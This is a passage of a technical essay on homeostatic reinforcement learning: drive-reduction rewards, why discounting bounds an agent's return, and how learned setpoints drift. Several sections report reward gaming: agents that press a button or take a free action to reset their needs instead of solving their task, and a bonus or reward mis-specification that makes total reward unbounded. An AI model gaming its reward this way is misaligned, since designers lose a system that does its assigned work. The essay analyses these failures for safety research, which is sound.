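# What goes wrong when an agent's homeostatic setpoints are learned rather than specified

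## Setpoints, drives and the reward for reducing them

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps internal variables, such as temperature, blood sugar and water, close to constant while its surroundings change. *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, a 2026 physiology review, calls this the classical view and credits it to Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon. The usual analogy is a thermostat. Someone turns the dial to 20 °C, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the heater runs whenever the temperature is below the number on the dial. That number is the setpoint, the value that counts as ideal.

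A homeostatic agent is a learning system whose reward depends on keeping some internal variable, such as stored energy, near a setpoint, so there is a point at which it has enough. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes that some researchers have proposed bounded, homeostatic objectives as a safer alternative to goals that AI systems pursue without limit, because they weaken the incentive for extreme actions. Most of the formal work takes the setpoint as given. But experience can move a setpoint, in animals and in any artificial agent that adapts its own targets, and then the stopping point may move with it or disappear. How much of the original guarantee still holds depends on exactly what it was, which takes a little algebra to work out.

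### An agent that has to learn to feed itself

A thermostat does not need to learn, because an engineer has already connected its one action to the one variable it controls. A hungry animal has to learn which things around it are food, where they are and how to reach them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) addressed this problem in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They observed that control-theory models of hunger can produce the command "go eat" but do not explain how an animal turns that command into a strategy for an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward, explains how behaviour follows from reward but not what makes anything rewarding. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, defines reward in terms of the body's needs and uses a learning algorithm to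 find out how to obtain it.

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent takes an action, moves from its current state to a new one and receives a number called the reward. It picks actions using a rule called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 1, delay makes no difference. A homeostatic agent's state consists of its situation in the world and its internal state, which is the level of whatever it regulates.

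If a designer gives such an agent one point per meal, the agent never has a reason to stop eating, since the thousandth meal adds as much reward as the first. An objective is satiable if the agent can meet it in full, after which more of the same brings either no gain or a loss. Rewarding the agent for reducing its hunger instead makes the objective satiable, if the designer defines the reward with some care.

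### Drive, and the reward for reducing it

Write h for the internal state and s for the setpoint. The drive, D, is the distance between them. For an agent with several internal variables Keramati and Gutkin define it as

D(h) = ( Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where the sum runs over the variables, and n and m are constants that control how steeply drive grows with deviation. Setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out in a recent restatement of the theory. (The 2014 paper gives 1 and 1 for this, which is right only when there is a single variable.) The drive-reduction reward is the fall in drive that an action brings about:

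r = D(before) − D(after)

If stored energy is the only variable, with a setpoint of 10 and n = m = 1, the drive is the gap between energy and 10. A meal adds 5 units.

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| 7 | 12 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 9 | 14 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The meal is the same in every row, but its value ranges from +5 to −5 depending on how much the agent needs it. At energy 7, the meal overshoots the setpoint but leaves the agent slightly closer to it than before, so the reward is small but positive. At 10, any food is a punishment. For the same reason, a bigger meal is not always better. An agent at energy 4 gains most from a meal of exactly 6 units, and each additional unit reduces the reward by one point. In earlier models, which multiplied the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation,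 a meal's value keeps rising with its size. Keramati and Gutkin present the drop in value for oversized meals as a testable difference between the two kinds of model.

Other choices of the constants make the agent behave more like an animal. With n = 4 and m = 2, the one-variable drive is the squared gap, so a unit of food is worth 11 at energy 4 but only 3 at energy 8. Keramati and Gutkin show that when n is greater than m and both exceed 1, hunger raises the value of food, an unrelated need such as thirst lowers it, and the agent prefers a guaranteed meal to a gamble with the same average. With all these choices, the drive is still lowest at the setpoint.

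Physiologists disagree about whether bodies contain setpoints. In 2018, *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* argued against them for blood calcium and glucose. According to the rival "settling point" theory, a stable level is only the point where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that any such balance can be rewritten as a drive function whose minimum is the settling point. The mathematics works whether or not the body contains a setpoint, so an artificial agent could also behave as though it had a setpoint that nobody specified.

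### Why maximising the reward keeps the agent near its setpoint

The central result of the 2014 paper is that, with discounting, the policy that collects the most drive-reduction reward is also the policy that keeps the agent closest to its setpoint over time. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice: with a minus sign as the end of one step, and with a plus sign, discounted once more, as the start of the next. D₁, for instance, contributes −D₁ + γD₁, which is −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

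return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, which its starting situation fixes. Since 1 − γ is positive, the agent can raise the return only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint. Collecting terms in the same way also works for an agent that runs forever, provided its drive stays bounded (derived here).

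A small example (derived here) shows the effect of discounting. Two agents start at drive 6 and have three steps. One reduces its drive directly, through 3, 0 and 0. The other's drive rises to 20, then falls to 10 and finally to 0. With γ = 0.9, the direct route returns 5.7 and the detour 3.1. With γ = 1, both return 6, because the detour's loss of 14 and its two gains of 10 add up to 6. Without discounting, the factor 1 − γ is zero, so the drives along the way drop out of the return. An undiscounted agent can therefore pass through a dangerous deviation without lowering its return, as long as it makes up the loss afterwards.

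Keramati and Gutkin explain this with a one-hour walk over hills from a drop-off point to a pickup point, where height stands for drive, descending earns reward and climbing costs it. A walker who discounts goes down at once, spends as long as possible in the valley and climbs only at the end. A walker who does not discount gets the same total by any route, since every climb pays for itself on the way down. (Their wording has the summed height depend only on the endpoints. In fact it is the sum of the climbs and descents that does, and this is the quantity the agent receives as reward.)

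Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, offers another way to see where the motivation comes from. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a number, its potential, and adds a reward of γ times the potential after a step minus the potential before it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that these extra rewards leave the set of best policies unchanged, because from a given starting state they add the same constant to every policy's return. If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping reward is D(before) − γD(after). The drive-reduction reward is that shaping reward minus a further (1 − γ)D(after) (derived here). Since the shaping reward doesn't affect which policy is best, the motivation comes entirely from the second term, a small penalty at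 every step for being away from the setpoint, which vanishes at γ = 1.

### A total that cannot grow

Without discounting, the sum of rewards collapses to its two ends:

total reward = D(start) − D(end)

Drive cannot be negative, so the total reward can never exceed D(start). *Satisfied, Not Solving* explains that an agent cannot collect more relief than the drive it began with. If the agent's internal state returns to where it started, its drive is the same at both ends and the total reward is zero. For example, a person who burns 5 units of energy and eats 5 units every day for forty years ends with a total of zero.

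With discounting, an agent's return still cannot exceed its initial drive (derived here). An agent that starts at drive 6, reaches the setpoint in one step and stays there gets the maximum return of 6, while one that stays at drive 6 forever gets 0. An agent can also get a small positive return by reaching the setpoint and then going back to drive 6, because the later loss is discounted, but repeating the trip never raises its total above 6. An agent already at its setpoint can get at most 0, and any excursion makes its return negative. With γ = 0.9, for example, moving to a drive of 5 and straight back gives −5 + 4.5 = −0.5. The objective is satiable in the sense that an agent at its setpoint has nothing more to gain, though it may have to keep working to stay there because bodies burn energy and batteries run down.

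The ceiling depends on counting losses as well as gains. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines this in a simulated agent that navigates a grid and earns shaping rewards for getting closer to the goal. The gains and losses in potential cancel over any cycle, but if the designer rewards only the gains, an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring squares can earn up to 0.118 every six steps. Repeated forever, this gives a discounted total of about 2.0 at γ = 0.99. It is easy to make the same mistake with homeostatic rewards. If a designer rewards meals for the drive they remove but never penalizes the agent for the hunger that builds up between them, each cycle of burning 5 units of energy and eating 5 earns +5 instead of 0, and the agent does best by burning energy as fast as it can (derived here).

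### Learning to stay close

The equivalence describes the best policy, which an agent still has to find by trial and error. An animal cannot try every internal state to learn which ones are bad, because, as Keramati and Gutkin note, a body that has gone past 45 °C does not recover. They therefore simulated an agent with one internal variable, which starts at 30 and has a setpoint of 0. The agent can only raise or lower the variable by one unit, and it initially assigns both actions the same value.

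At first the agent moves at random. The chance of making the same choice z times in a row is 2^−z, so it almost always turns back before going far. When it returns to a level it has already left in the wrong direction, it has been punished once for that step and is less likely to repeat it. Over a million trials, the agent never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. In a second run of 100,000 agents with 1,500 trials each, the average level converged on the setpoint, and the largest deviation was 61.

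In the reported simulations, the boundary persists when the exploration rate, the constants in the drive function and the discount factor are varied, even at γ = 1. This seems to conflict with the algebra, probably because the algebra ranks finished policies, whereas a learner with limited experience still reacts to the immediate penalty of each step, and because the runs without discounting also began at the setpoint. The simulated world is also an easy test, since each action moves the agent by one unit, nothing else disturbs its internal state, and no mistake is irreversible. The result makes it plausible that a homeostatic learner will stay safe while it learns, but does not guarantee this for an agent whose single actions can have large effects.

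### Anticipation with a fixed setpoint

Bodies also act before anything has gone wrong, as when people eat ahead of a long journey. The theory of allostasis, which *The Constrained Disorder Principle* credits to Sterling and Eyer, treats this as the normal case. The brain predicts demand and adjusts the setpoints to match, so they rarely stay constant. If this were the only way to get anticipation, a designer who wanted a far-sighted agent would have to let its setpoints move.

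An agent can learn to anticipate a disturbance without changing its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. When the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with a fixed temperature setpoint learned the same response, because warming up early causes a small deviation but prevents a bigger one. Yoshida and colleagues make the more general point that learning over a long horizon can produce behaviour that looks allostatic even though the setpoint has not moved. So the need for foresight is not, by itself, a reason to give an agent setpoints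 it can change.

### What the guarantee requires

The cancellation behind all these results requires the drive at the end of one step to equal the drive at the start of the next. If the setpoint shifts in between, the two drives differ even though the internal state has not changed, so they no longer cancel.

The reward must also reflect the agent's real condition, which requires an accurate measure of its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin assume the agent has one, and suggest that noisy self-perception might help to explain disorders such as anorexia. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulates a forager that has to manage hunger, thirst and suffocation while reading its own body through unreliable sensors. The forager survived 20% of its trials when each reading was right 65% of the time, and 41% when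 it concentrated the same total precision on whichever need it believed most urgent. It does not learn from a drive-reduction reward but uses active inference, a framework in which agents act to make their observations match their predictions. The figures therefore do not carry over directly, but the dependence on accurate readings should.

An agent that computes its reward when it eats, before digestion, also needs an unbiased estimate of how the food will affect its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin say that the equivalence fails without one, and give as an example the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

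Finally, the reward must not include any gain other than the change in drive. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus T for very tasty food. With a squared drive and a portion that adds K units, they show that the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 20 on a portion of 5 makes an agent with a setpoint of 10 treat that food as though the setpoint were 12. Their simulated agent settled above its true setpoint. The equivalence holds for each portion, but total reward no longer has a ceiling, because every cycle of eating a portion of the tasty food and burning it off adds T (derived here). An observer who saw only where the agent's energy levelled off could not tell whether its setpoint had risen or its reward included a bonus.

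### Deep and continuous versions

In the original model, the internal state does not change when the agent does nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) objected in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that such an agent need reach its setpoint only once and can then rest forever, which no animal can do. They let the internal state drift by itself and moved the theory to continuous time. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) developed the model further in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. The continuous version of the equivalence is V = d + ln(γ)J, where V is the return, d the current drive and J the discounted total of drive from now on. Because ln(γ) is negative, maximising V again means minimising J. Their neural-network agent, which tires and has to sleep, learned to find two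 resources and keep their levels close to setpoints of 1 and 2. The plots of individual runs in the paper show that the method can work but give little evidence of how reliably it does.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated four-legged animal eight motorised joints and two nutrients to balance. Its reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the setpoint, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. It learned to walk and forage with no separate reward for either. In the published settings, each episode starts within one sixth of a unit of the setpoint on both nutrients, so the starting drive is at most 1/18. The homeostatic part of the reward can therefore total no more than about 5.6 over an episode of up to 60,000 steps, although one well-timed meal can be worth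 a full point (derived here).

The difference-of-drives reward also seems to work well in practice. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards in deep agents and found that this one performed best. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, instead treated homeostasis as the problem of keeping running totals of reward near a target. They trained a single agent to play the video game Pong that could aim for different specific scores, which they chose by changing one of its inputs.

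In all of these systems a person picks the target. The target is zero for both nutrients in the four-legged animal and a chosen score in Pong. Even the forager of Grimbly and colleagues, which has no reward function, has a built-in preference for full reserves. In the 2014 theory, evolution sets the target. Keramati and Gutkin treated the fixed setpoint as a simplification and suggested relaxing it. They wrote that a setpoint that adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance, and through it addiction and obesity. A later model of cocaine addiction followed this suggestion.

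Once the setpoint can move, drive can fall either because the internal state approaches the setpoint, which is what the reward was meant to encourage, or because the setpoint approaches the internal state. The setpoint can also move away, putting an agent that had enough into deficit even though it has lost nothing. With a fixed setpoint, total reward was limited to D(start) − D(end) because both drives were distances from the same point. If experience determines that point, it is unclear whether the agent can still reach a state in which it has enough.

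## How a setpoint can be learned

The designer of a homeostatic agent may not know the right setpoints in advance. For example, nobody can say beforehand how much charge a robot should hold in reserve in an unmapped mine, and the right reserve may differ between mines or change when a tunnel floods. Khan and Lowe (2024), in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, object to fixed setpoints because a fixed value suits one kind of environment and leaves little room to adapt to another. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write that preferences can change over time and that designers may lack the knowledge to specify them.

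Theories of animal motivation have a similar gap. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that they leave the origin of setpoints to evolution. To make a setpoint learnable, a designer has to connect it to some signal. The setpoint then follows that signal, even if the signal doesn't track what the designer cared about.

### Search by an outer process

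Evolution did not calculate the best body temperature. It tried variants over many lifetimes and kept the ones whose owners reproduced. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. Take a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could use, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that gives each whole lifetime a score. The optimal reward function is

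r* = the r that maximises the average of F(lifetime of the agent using r)

where the average runs over the environments. The agent itself learns only from r. An outer process compares the scores and picks the winner. If the candidates are drive-reduction rewards with different setpoints, the outer process picks a setpoint.

The best reward function can look quite unlike the fitness function. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, which amounts to a thirst penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties around that value beat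 having none, and some rewards made water so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough. A designer would be unlikely to guess the right penalty, which is a good reason to search for it.

Trying every candidate soon requires too much computation. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) describes a method that requires less, adjusting the reward's parameters step by step in whichever direction raises the outer score.

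Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, applied this kind of search to homeostatic drives. The agents solve small grid puzzles with keys and doors. They have four needs, which they relieve by seeing a new view, picking up an object, putting one down, or operating a door or box. The search set each need's weight, how much an event relieves it, and how fast it grows back. The ideal level of each need is zero unless its weight is negative, which reverses the drive and makes a full need the ideal (derived here). The search could therefore move a setpoint only from one end of the scale to the other.

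After 1,560 training runs, the selected drives helped agents learn both of the puzzles used in the search. On a third puzzle, they worked better than training on the task alone, a novelty bonus or the best drives from a random search. But agents with these drives solved it in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents given a hand-designed reward that singled out the relevant key and door solved it in all 20. Metoyer then gave the agents a free action that emptied every need at once. On one of the original puzzles, the number of runs that solved it fell from 20 out of 20 to 4. The search had not included this action, so it could not select drives for resisting it. Metoyer recommends that the search include any exploit the designer can foresee.

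A searched setpoint therefore reflects the fitness score in the environments that the search sampled. Its big advantage for the guarantee is that it stays fixed for the agent's whole life if the search ends before that life begins. The drives then cancel from step to step, as they do when a designer picks the number. In Metoyer's test, the drive rewards in an episode never added up to more than the starting drive, apart from a rounding error, even with the free action available, but most of the agents still failed to do the task.

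### Averages of past states

The simplest way to adjust a setpoint during an agent's life is to move it a small fraction η of the way towards the current internal state at every step:

s ← s + η(h − s)

With η = 0.1, an agent with a setpoint of 10 and an energy level of 6 moves its setpoint a tenth of the way toward its current level, to 9.6. The update doesn't depend on whether 6 is healthy. It makes the setpoint track what the agent is used to, which is fine if the agent has mostly been in good condition. Over many updates, the setpoint can move far from its initial value. Aspiration levels, which are learned standards for what counts as good enough, often follow the same rule with payoffs in place of internal states.

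Active inference arrives at something similar from a different starting point. Instead of a reward, the agent has a probability distribution over states or observations, which researchers in the field call its preferences. It favours actions that it expects to produce observations matching that distribution, and also actions that will teach it something. Preferring a state and expecting to be in it are, formally, the same thing. A setpoint is the peak of the distribution. If the preferences over h form a bell curve centred on s with variance σ², the cost of a state, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, comes to

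(h − s)²/(2σ²) + a constant

This is the squared drive up to scaling, with a narrower curve giving a stronger drive (derived here).

A person usually writes the agent's preferences, and these strongly affect how well it performs. In simulations by Sajid, Ball and colleagues, an agent had to cross a small frozen lake to reach a goal and avoid a hole. With preferences that made success about 3,000 times more expected than failure, it scored 99.9 out of 100 when its moves had predictable results. With flat preferences it scored 50, because it did not prefer the goal to the hole. Yet researchers have paid hardly any attention to how a designer should choose preferences, according to Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. They compared four agents with different preferences on a navigation task. Adding intermediate goals gave the best performance,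 but the agents learned less about how their world worked.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, let the agent form its own preferences. The agent keeps a count for each kind of state, starting from equal counts. After each episode it adds the states it visited, and it turns the counts into preferences by dividing each one by the total. Suppose there are three colours, each with a starting count of 1, and the agent sees grey seven times. Its preference for grey is then 8/10, up from 1/3. With counts d and an increment of α per observation, the update for each category is

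new preference = old preference + [α/(total count + α)] × (observation − old preference)

where the observation is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. So this is a running average too, but one whose steps shrink as the counts build up (both derived here). Early experience counts for more than it would at a constant η, since it shapes what the agent goes looking for.

On an unchanging frozen lake with no reward, the agents settled into a small area and became increasingly confident that they preferred it. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed on every step, they again headed for one of two favourite places. In a 3D room with coloured floor tiles, agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and any that started next to a wall stayed there. Some agents in the 2019 lake simulations learned to seek out holes because they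 had come across them first.

The preferences matched what the agents had seen, which depended partly on where they had gone. Nobody had chosen walls or holes as a target. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who uses the method gives up control over the agent's behaviour, and they advise against it for autonomous vehicles unless someone supervises the preferences.

### Adjustment by a stress signal

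A designer can also tie the setpoint to a measure of how hard conditions are. Khan and Lowe used a signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol. Their simulated agent starts with an energy setpoint of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, loses 0.03 per step and regains 0.4 by eating. Its cortisol level moves the setpoint. That level depends on the agent's prediction errors, the gaps between what it expected to observe and what it observed. The new setpoint made the agent eat more and kept its energy elevated.

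The most useful test of whether such adjustments help is a simulation by Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*. Six agents share a grid and need both food and company. At each moment an agent pursues whichever need scores higher on a fixed formula, the shortfall from the setpoint multiplied by a factor that grows with the food or company in view. Its stress level C, between 0 and 1, changes at the rate

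dC/dt = 0.005 × (average shortfall − average availability of food and company)

and the energy setpoint responds:

ds/dt = −2 × dC/dt + 0.001 × (0.7 − s)

Rising stress lowers the setpoint, so the agent makes do with less, and falling stress raises it again. The second term always pulls the setpoint towards a fixed anchor of 0.7. If stress holds steady, this pull halves the remaining distance in about 690 steps (derived here). Khan also confines the setpoint to the range from 0.5 to 1.0. These limits matter because a rapid rise in stress of only 0.1 is enough to push the setpoint from 0.7 to its floor (derived here).

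Khan compared three kinds of regulation. Homeostatic agents kept their setpoints fixed. Allostatic agents used the update above. Social allostatic agents used it too, and had a signal modelled on oxytocin. This signal rose when agents groomed each other, made them slower to become aggressive under stress and reduced the importance of rank. Khan tested each kind in three environments. The first always had four food items. In the second, the supply fell gradually from four to one and then recovered. In the third, it jumped between four and one every 2,000 steps. Khan ran each of the nine combinations 24 times, for 30,000 steps per run.

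| Comparison | Average gain in length of life | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Allostatic over homeostatic | 13% | 0.3% to 26% |
| Social allostatic over allostatic | 19% | 7% to 31% |
| Social allostatic over homeostatic | 29% | 18% to 40% |

The gaps widened as the food supply became more variable. The first row is the relevant comparison for movable setpoints because its two groups differ only in whether the energy setpoint moves. The gain there is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but its lower end is close to zero. The larger gains need the social signal, which doesn't act directly on the energy setpoint. It isn't obvious why needing less food in hard times should prolong life, since it leaves a smaller reserve. Perhaps six agents sharing one food item live longer on average when none of them eats more than it needs.

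Khan also reports that social allostatic agents stayed closer to their setpoints than homeostatic ones. This is weaker evidence than how long the agents lived, because a setpoint that drops towards a hungry agent's energy level shrinks the measured deviation without feeding the agent. The simulation also leaves out any downside to adapting, which Khan calls a critical limitation. The agents follow a fixed formula instead of learning to maximise a reward, so they could not have learned to move the setpoint to feel less hungry.

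The two cortisol models also move the setpoint in opposite directions. Under stress, one raises it, so the agent stocks up, and the other lowers it, so the agent economises. Stocking up could be sensible if food is about to run out, and economising if it already has. A stress signal indicates that something is wrong, but the designer still has to decide whether it should raise or lower the setpoint.

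### Inference from people

A setpoint can also come from watching what people do. If someone turns the heating up whenever the room is below 19 °C and down whenever it is above 21 °C, 20 °C is a good guess at what they want. More generally, a system can start with a probability for each candidate setpoint and update it by Bayes' rule:

P(s | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | s) × P(s)

The term P(behaviour | s) has to come from an assumption about how people act when they want s. Ratings or corrections can replace behaviour as evidence. The learned setpoint fits what people did, but it matches what they want only as far as that assumption is right. For example, someone who never touches the dial because they can't find it looks satisfied. The system also influences its own evidence. People in an underheated flat may buy thicker jumpers and stop complaining.

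There is little direct evidence on how homeostatic agents can learn setpoints. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) describes a 2007 experiment by Broekens in which people's emotional reactions helped an agent learn a grid-world task faster. Learning a task from such feedback is different from learning a setpoint, and Moerland et al. found few other studies of emotion as a teaching signal.

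### The setpoint in the reward and the one the agent pursues

So far, "setpoint" has meant the value written into the reward or the preferences. A trained agent also has a target, which is the level its behaviour actually steers towards. Training produces that target, so it is always learned, even if the designer specified the written setpoint precisely.

The difference is easiest to see after training. If a designer trains a policy with a setpoint of 10 and changes the number in the reward function to 8 once training has ended, the agent keeps steering towards 10 because the policy no longer uses the reward. The exception is a policy that takes the setpoint as an input, as the Pong player of Ávila Pires and colleagues did.

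The reward that works best in training can also differ from the goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, a new worm appears at the end of a different corridor. When rewarded only for eating worms, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 when it moved at random. With the best reward they found, which was mostly a bonus for actions the bird had not tried recently, it ate 408.7. The worm-only reward described the goal exactly, but the bird got stuck because it planned with a model that could not keep track of where worms might be.

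In an earlier study that Metoyer describes, agents with a bounded homeostatic reward stopped solving the task and learned to press a button that reset their needs, even though solving the task was the best policy under that reward. Language models can also fail to maintain a target that their instructions state explicitly.

An observer also can't infer the written setpoint directly from behaviour, because an agent may leave a fixed setpoint on purpose, as the rats did when they warmed themselves ahead of the ethanol. Yoshida and colleagues add the example of fever, in which a temporarily higher temperature can help the body fight an infection and so reduce its total deviation over time.

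Fixing the written setpoint therefore rules out only some of the ways an agent's stopping point can shift. The table below covers the written setpoint. If the agent's actions affect the signal that moves this setpoint, the agent may learn to reduce its drive by influencing the signal.

| Route | Signal that moves the setpoint | Do the agent's own actions affect the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Search by an outer process | Fitness or a designer's score, compared across lifetimes | Yes during the search, because the score depends on behaviour. Not afterwards, if the setpoint is then fixed |
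| Running average | The agent's past internal states | Yes, directly |
| Stress or demand signal | In Khan's model, shortfalls from the setpoints and the food and company in view | Partly. The agent affects its shortfalls and what it sees, but not the overall food supply |
| Preferences learned in active inference | Counts of the states the agent has visited or observed | Yes, directly |
| Inference from people | What people do, correct or approve of | Yes, through what people experience and how they adapt to it |

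## How a learned setpoint drifts

When the setpoint is a running average of the agent's past internal states, the state and the setpoint move towards each other. They soon meet, but the place where they meet depends on everything that has pushed the agent along the way. A model with two equations is enough to show this. (All calculations for the model and its variants are derived here.)

### Two variables that chase each other

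At each step, the state and the setpoint change to

h' = h + k(s − h) + w

s' = s + α(h − s)

The fraction of the gap that the agent closes in one step is k. The disturbance w is anything else that changes the state, such as a cold night or a missed meal. The setpoint's learning rate is α, which plays the same role as η in the running average above. The model leaves out reward because the agent already knows how to correct deviations.

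Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the gap at the next step:

s' − h' = (1 − α − k)(s − h) − w

With k = 0.5 and α = 0.01, 49% of the gap remains after one step and less than 0.1% after ten, not counting what new disturbances add. By this measure, the agent regulates itself well.

The weighted sum αh + ks behaves differently. The agent's correction adds αk(s − h) to it, the setpoint update adds kα(h − s), and these cancel:

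αh' + ks' = αh + ks + αw

Only disturbances change the sum. Dividing it by α + k gives the level at which the state and setpoint would meet if the disturbances stopped. Each disturbance permanently moves this level by αw/(α + k), or about 2% of w. For example, if something pushes the state down by 1 unit, the state climbs most of the way back while the setpoint falls slightly to meet it. They end up together about 0.02 units below where they started, and nothing returns them to the old level because neither equation contains it.

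If the disturbances are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the level follows a random walk, and its typical distance from the starting level still keeps growing. The level's standard deviation after n steps is 0.0196 × √n, which is 1.96 after 10,000 steps and 19.6 after a million.

A disturbance that always pushes in the same direction does more damage. With a fixed setpoint, a constant push of −0.1 leaves the state 0.2 below its target, where the agent's correction of 0.5 × 0.2 offsets the push. With the learned setpoint, the common level falls by 0.00196 per step, or 19.6 units over 10,000 steps. If the push stops after 1,000 steps, the agent with a fixed setpoint recovers almost at once, while the agent with a learned setpoint stays about 2 units lower permanently.

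Slower learning only delays the drift. With α = 0.001, the level takes about 100,000 steps to fall 20 units. A learning rate that shrinks over time, like the one in the preference counts of Sajid and colleagues, helps more. If α starts at 1/100 and falls to 1/101, 1/102 and so on, the constant push moves the setpoint only about 0.9 units in the first 10,000 steps, although the setpoint never quite stops moving.

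### Why the drive stays small

An agent in this model cannot use its drive to detect the drift. Under the constant push, the gap between state and setpoint settles at 0.196, compared with 0.2 for a fixed setpoint. Under random disturbances, the gap's standard deviation is 1.147, compared with 1.155. Someone who monitored only the drive would conclude that the drifting agent was regulating itself slightly better.

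Both equations depend only on the difference between s and h. Adding 5 to both changes neither the agent's behavior nor the size of its drive, so the drive cannot show whether the agent is holding its energy at 10 or at 5. Detecting the drift requires an outside reference, such as a record of the original setpoint.

In a real agent, the drift may end when something breaks. Suppose stored energy starts at its setpoint of 10 and the agent dies at 0. Under the constant push of −0.1, the agent runs out of energy after about 5,000 steps, and its drive never exceeds 0.2 before then.

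Kim's *Systems Archetypes at a Glance* describes a similar pattern in organisations, called "Drifting Goals". People who are missing a goal lower it a little at a time, and their performance gradually falls too.

### Adding an anchor

Adding an anchor at s₀, like the one in Khan's simulation of food and company, changes the update to

s' = s + α(h − s) + λ(s₀ − s)

With λ = 0.001, the strength Khan used, the constant push of −0.1 no longer moves the setpoint indefinitely. The state still settles 0.2 below the setpoint, which lowers the setpoint by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 per step. The anchor raises it by 0.001 per step for each unit it is below s₀, so the two effects balance when the setpoint is 2 units below s₀.

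The table compares the three cases after 10,000 steps of the constant push. Each agent starts with its state and setpoint at s₀.

| Setpoint | Change in setpoint | Change in state | Measured drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Learned, no anchor | −19.6 | −19.8 | 0.196 |
| Learned, with anchor | −2.0 | −2.2 | 0.2 |

In general, the setpoint is displaced by (α/λ) × (w/k). A fixed setpoint would leave an error of w/k, so the displacement with the anchor here is ten times that error. Random disturbances now make the setpoint fluctuate around s₀ with a standard deviation of about 0.44, however long the agent runs, instead of producing a random walk. After a temporary disturbance, the setpoint gradually returns towards s₀.

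The anchored agent's drive is 0.2, the same as that of an agent with a fixed setpoint, although its state is eleven times as far from s₀. So an anchor limits the drift, but the agent still can't detect it from its drive.

Barlas and Yasarcan (2007), in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, simulated both the drift and the recovery. In their model, managers announce a goal, but the staff work towards an implicit goal, which gradually follows their average past performance. Because performance starts far below the announced goal and can improve only slowly, the implicit goal falls a long way, sometimes below current performance. When Barlas and Yasarcan gave the announced goal a weight of 0.5 in forming the implicit one, the implicit goal fell at first, then recovered, and performance eventually approached the announced goal.

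That recovery is more complete than the anchor's in the table, probably because the staff add effort to offset an estimate of how much performance decays by itself. This cancels the steady push, and an agent that did the same would also bring its setpoint back to s₀. Barlas and Yasarcan consider guaranteed recovery a weakness of this version, since people who think they cannot reach a goal in time may keep lowering it.

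### Parameter drift in adaptive control

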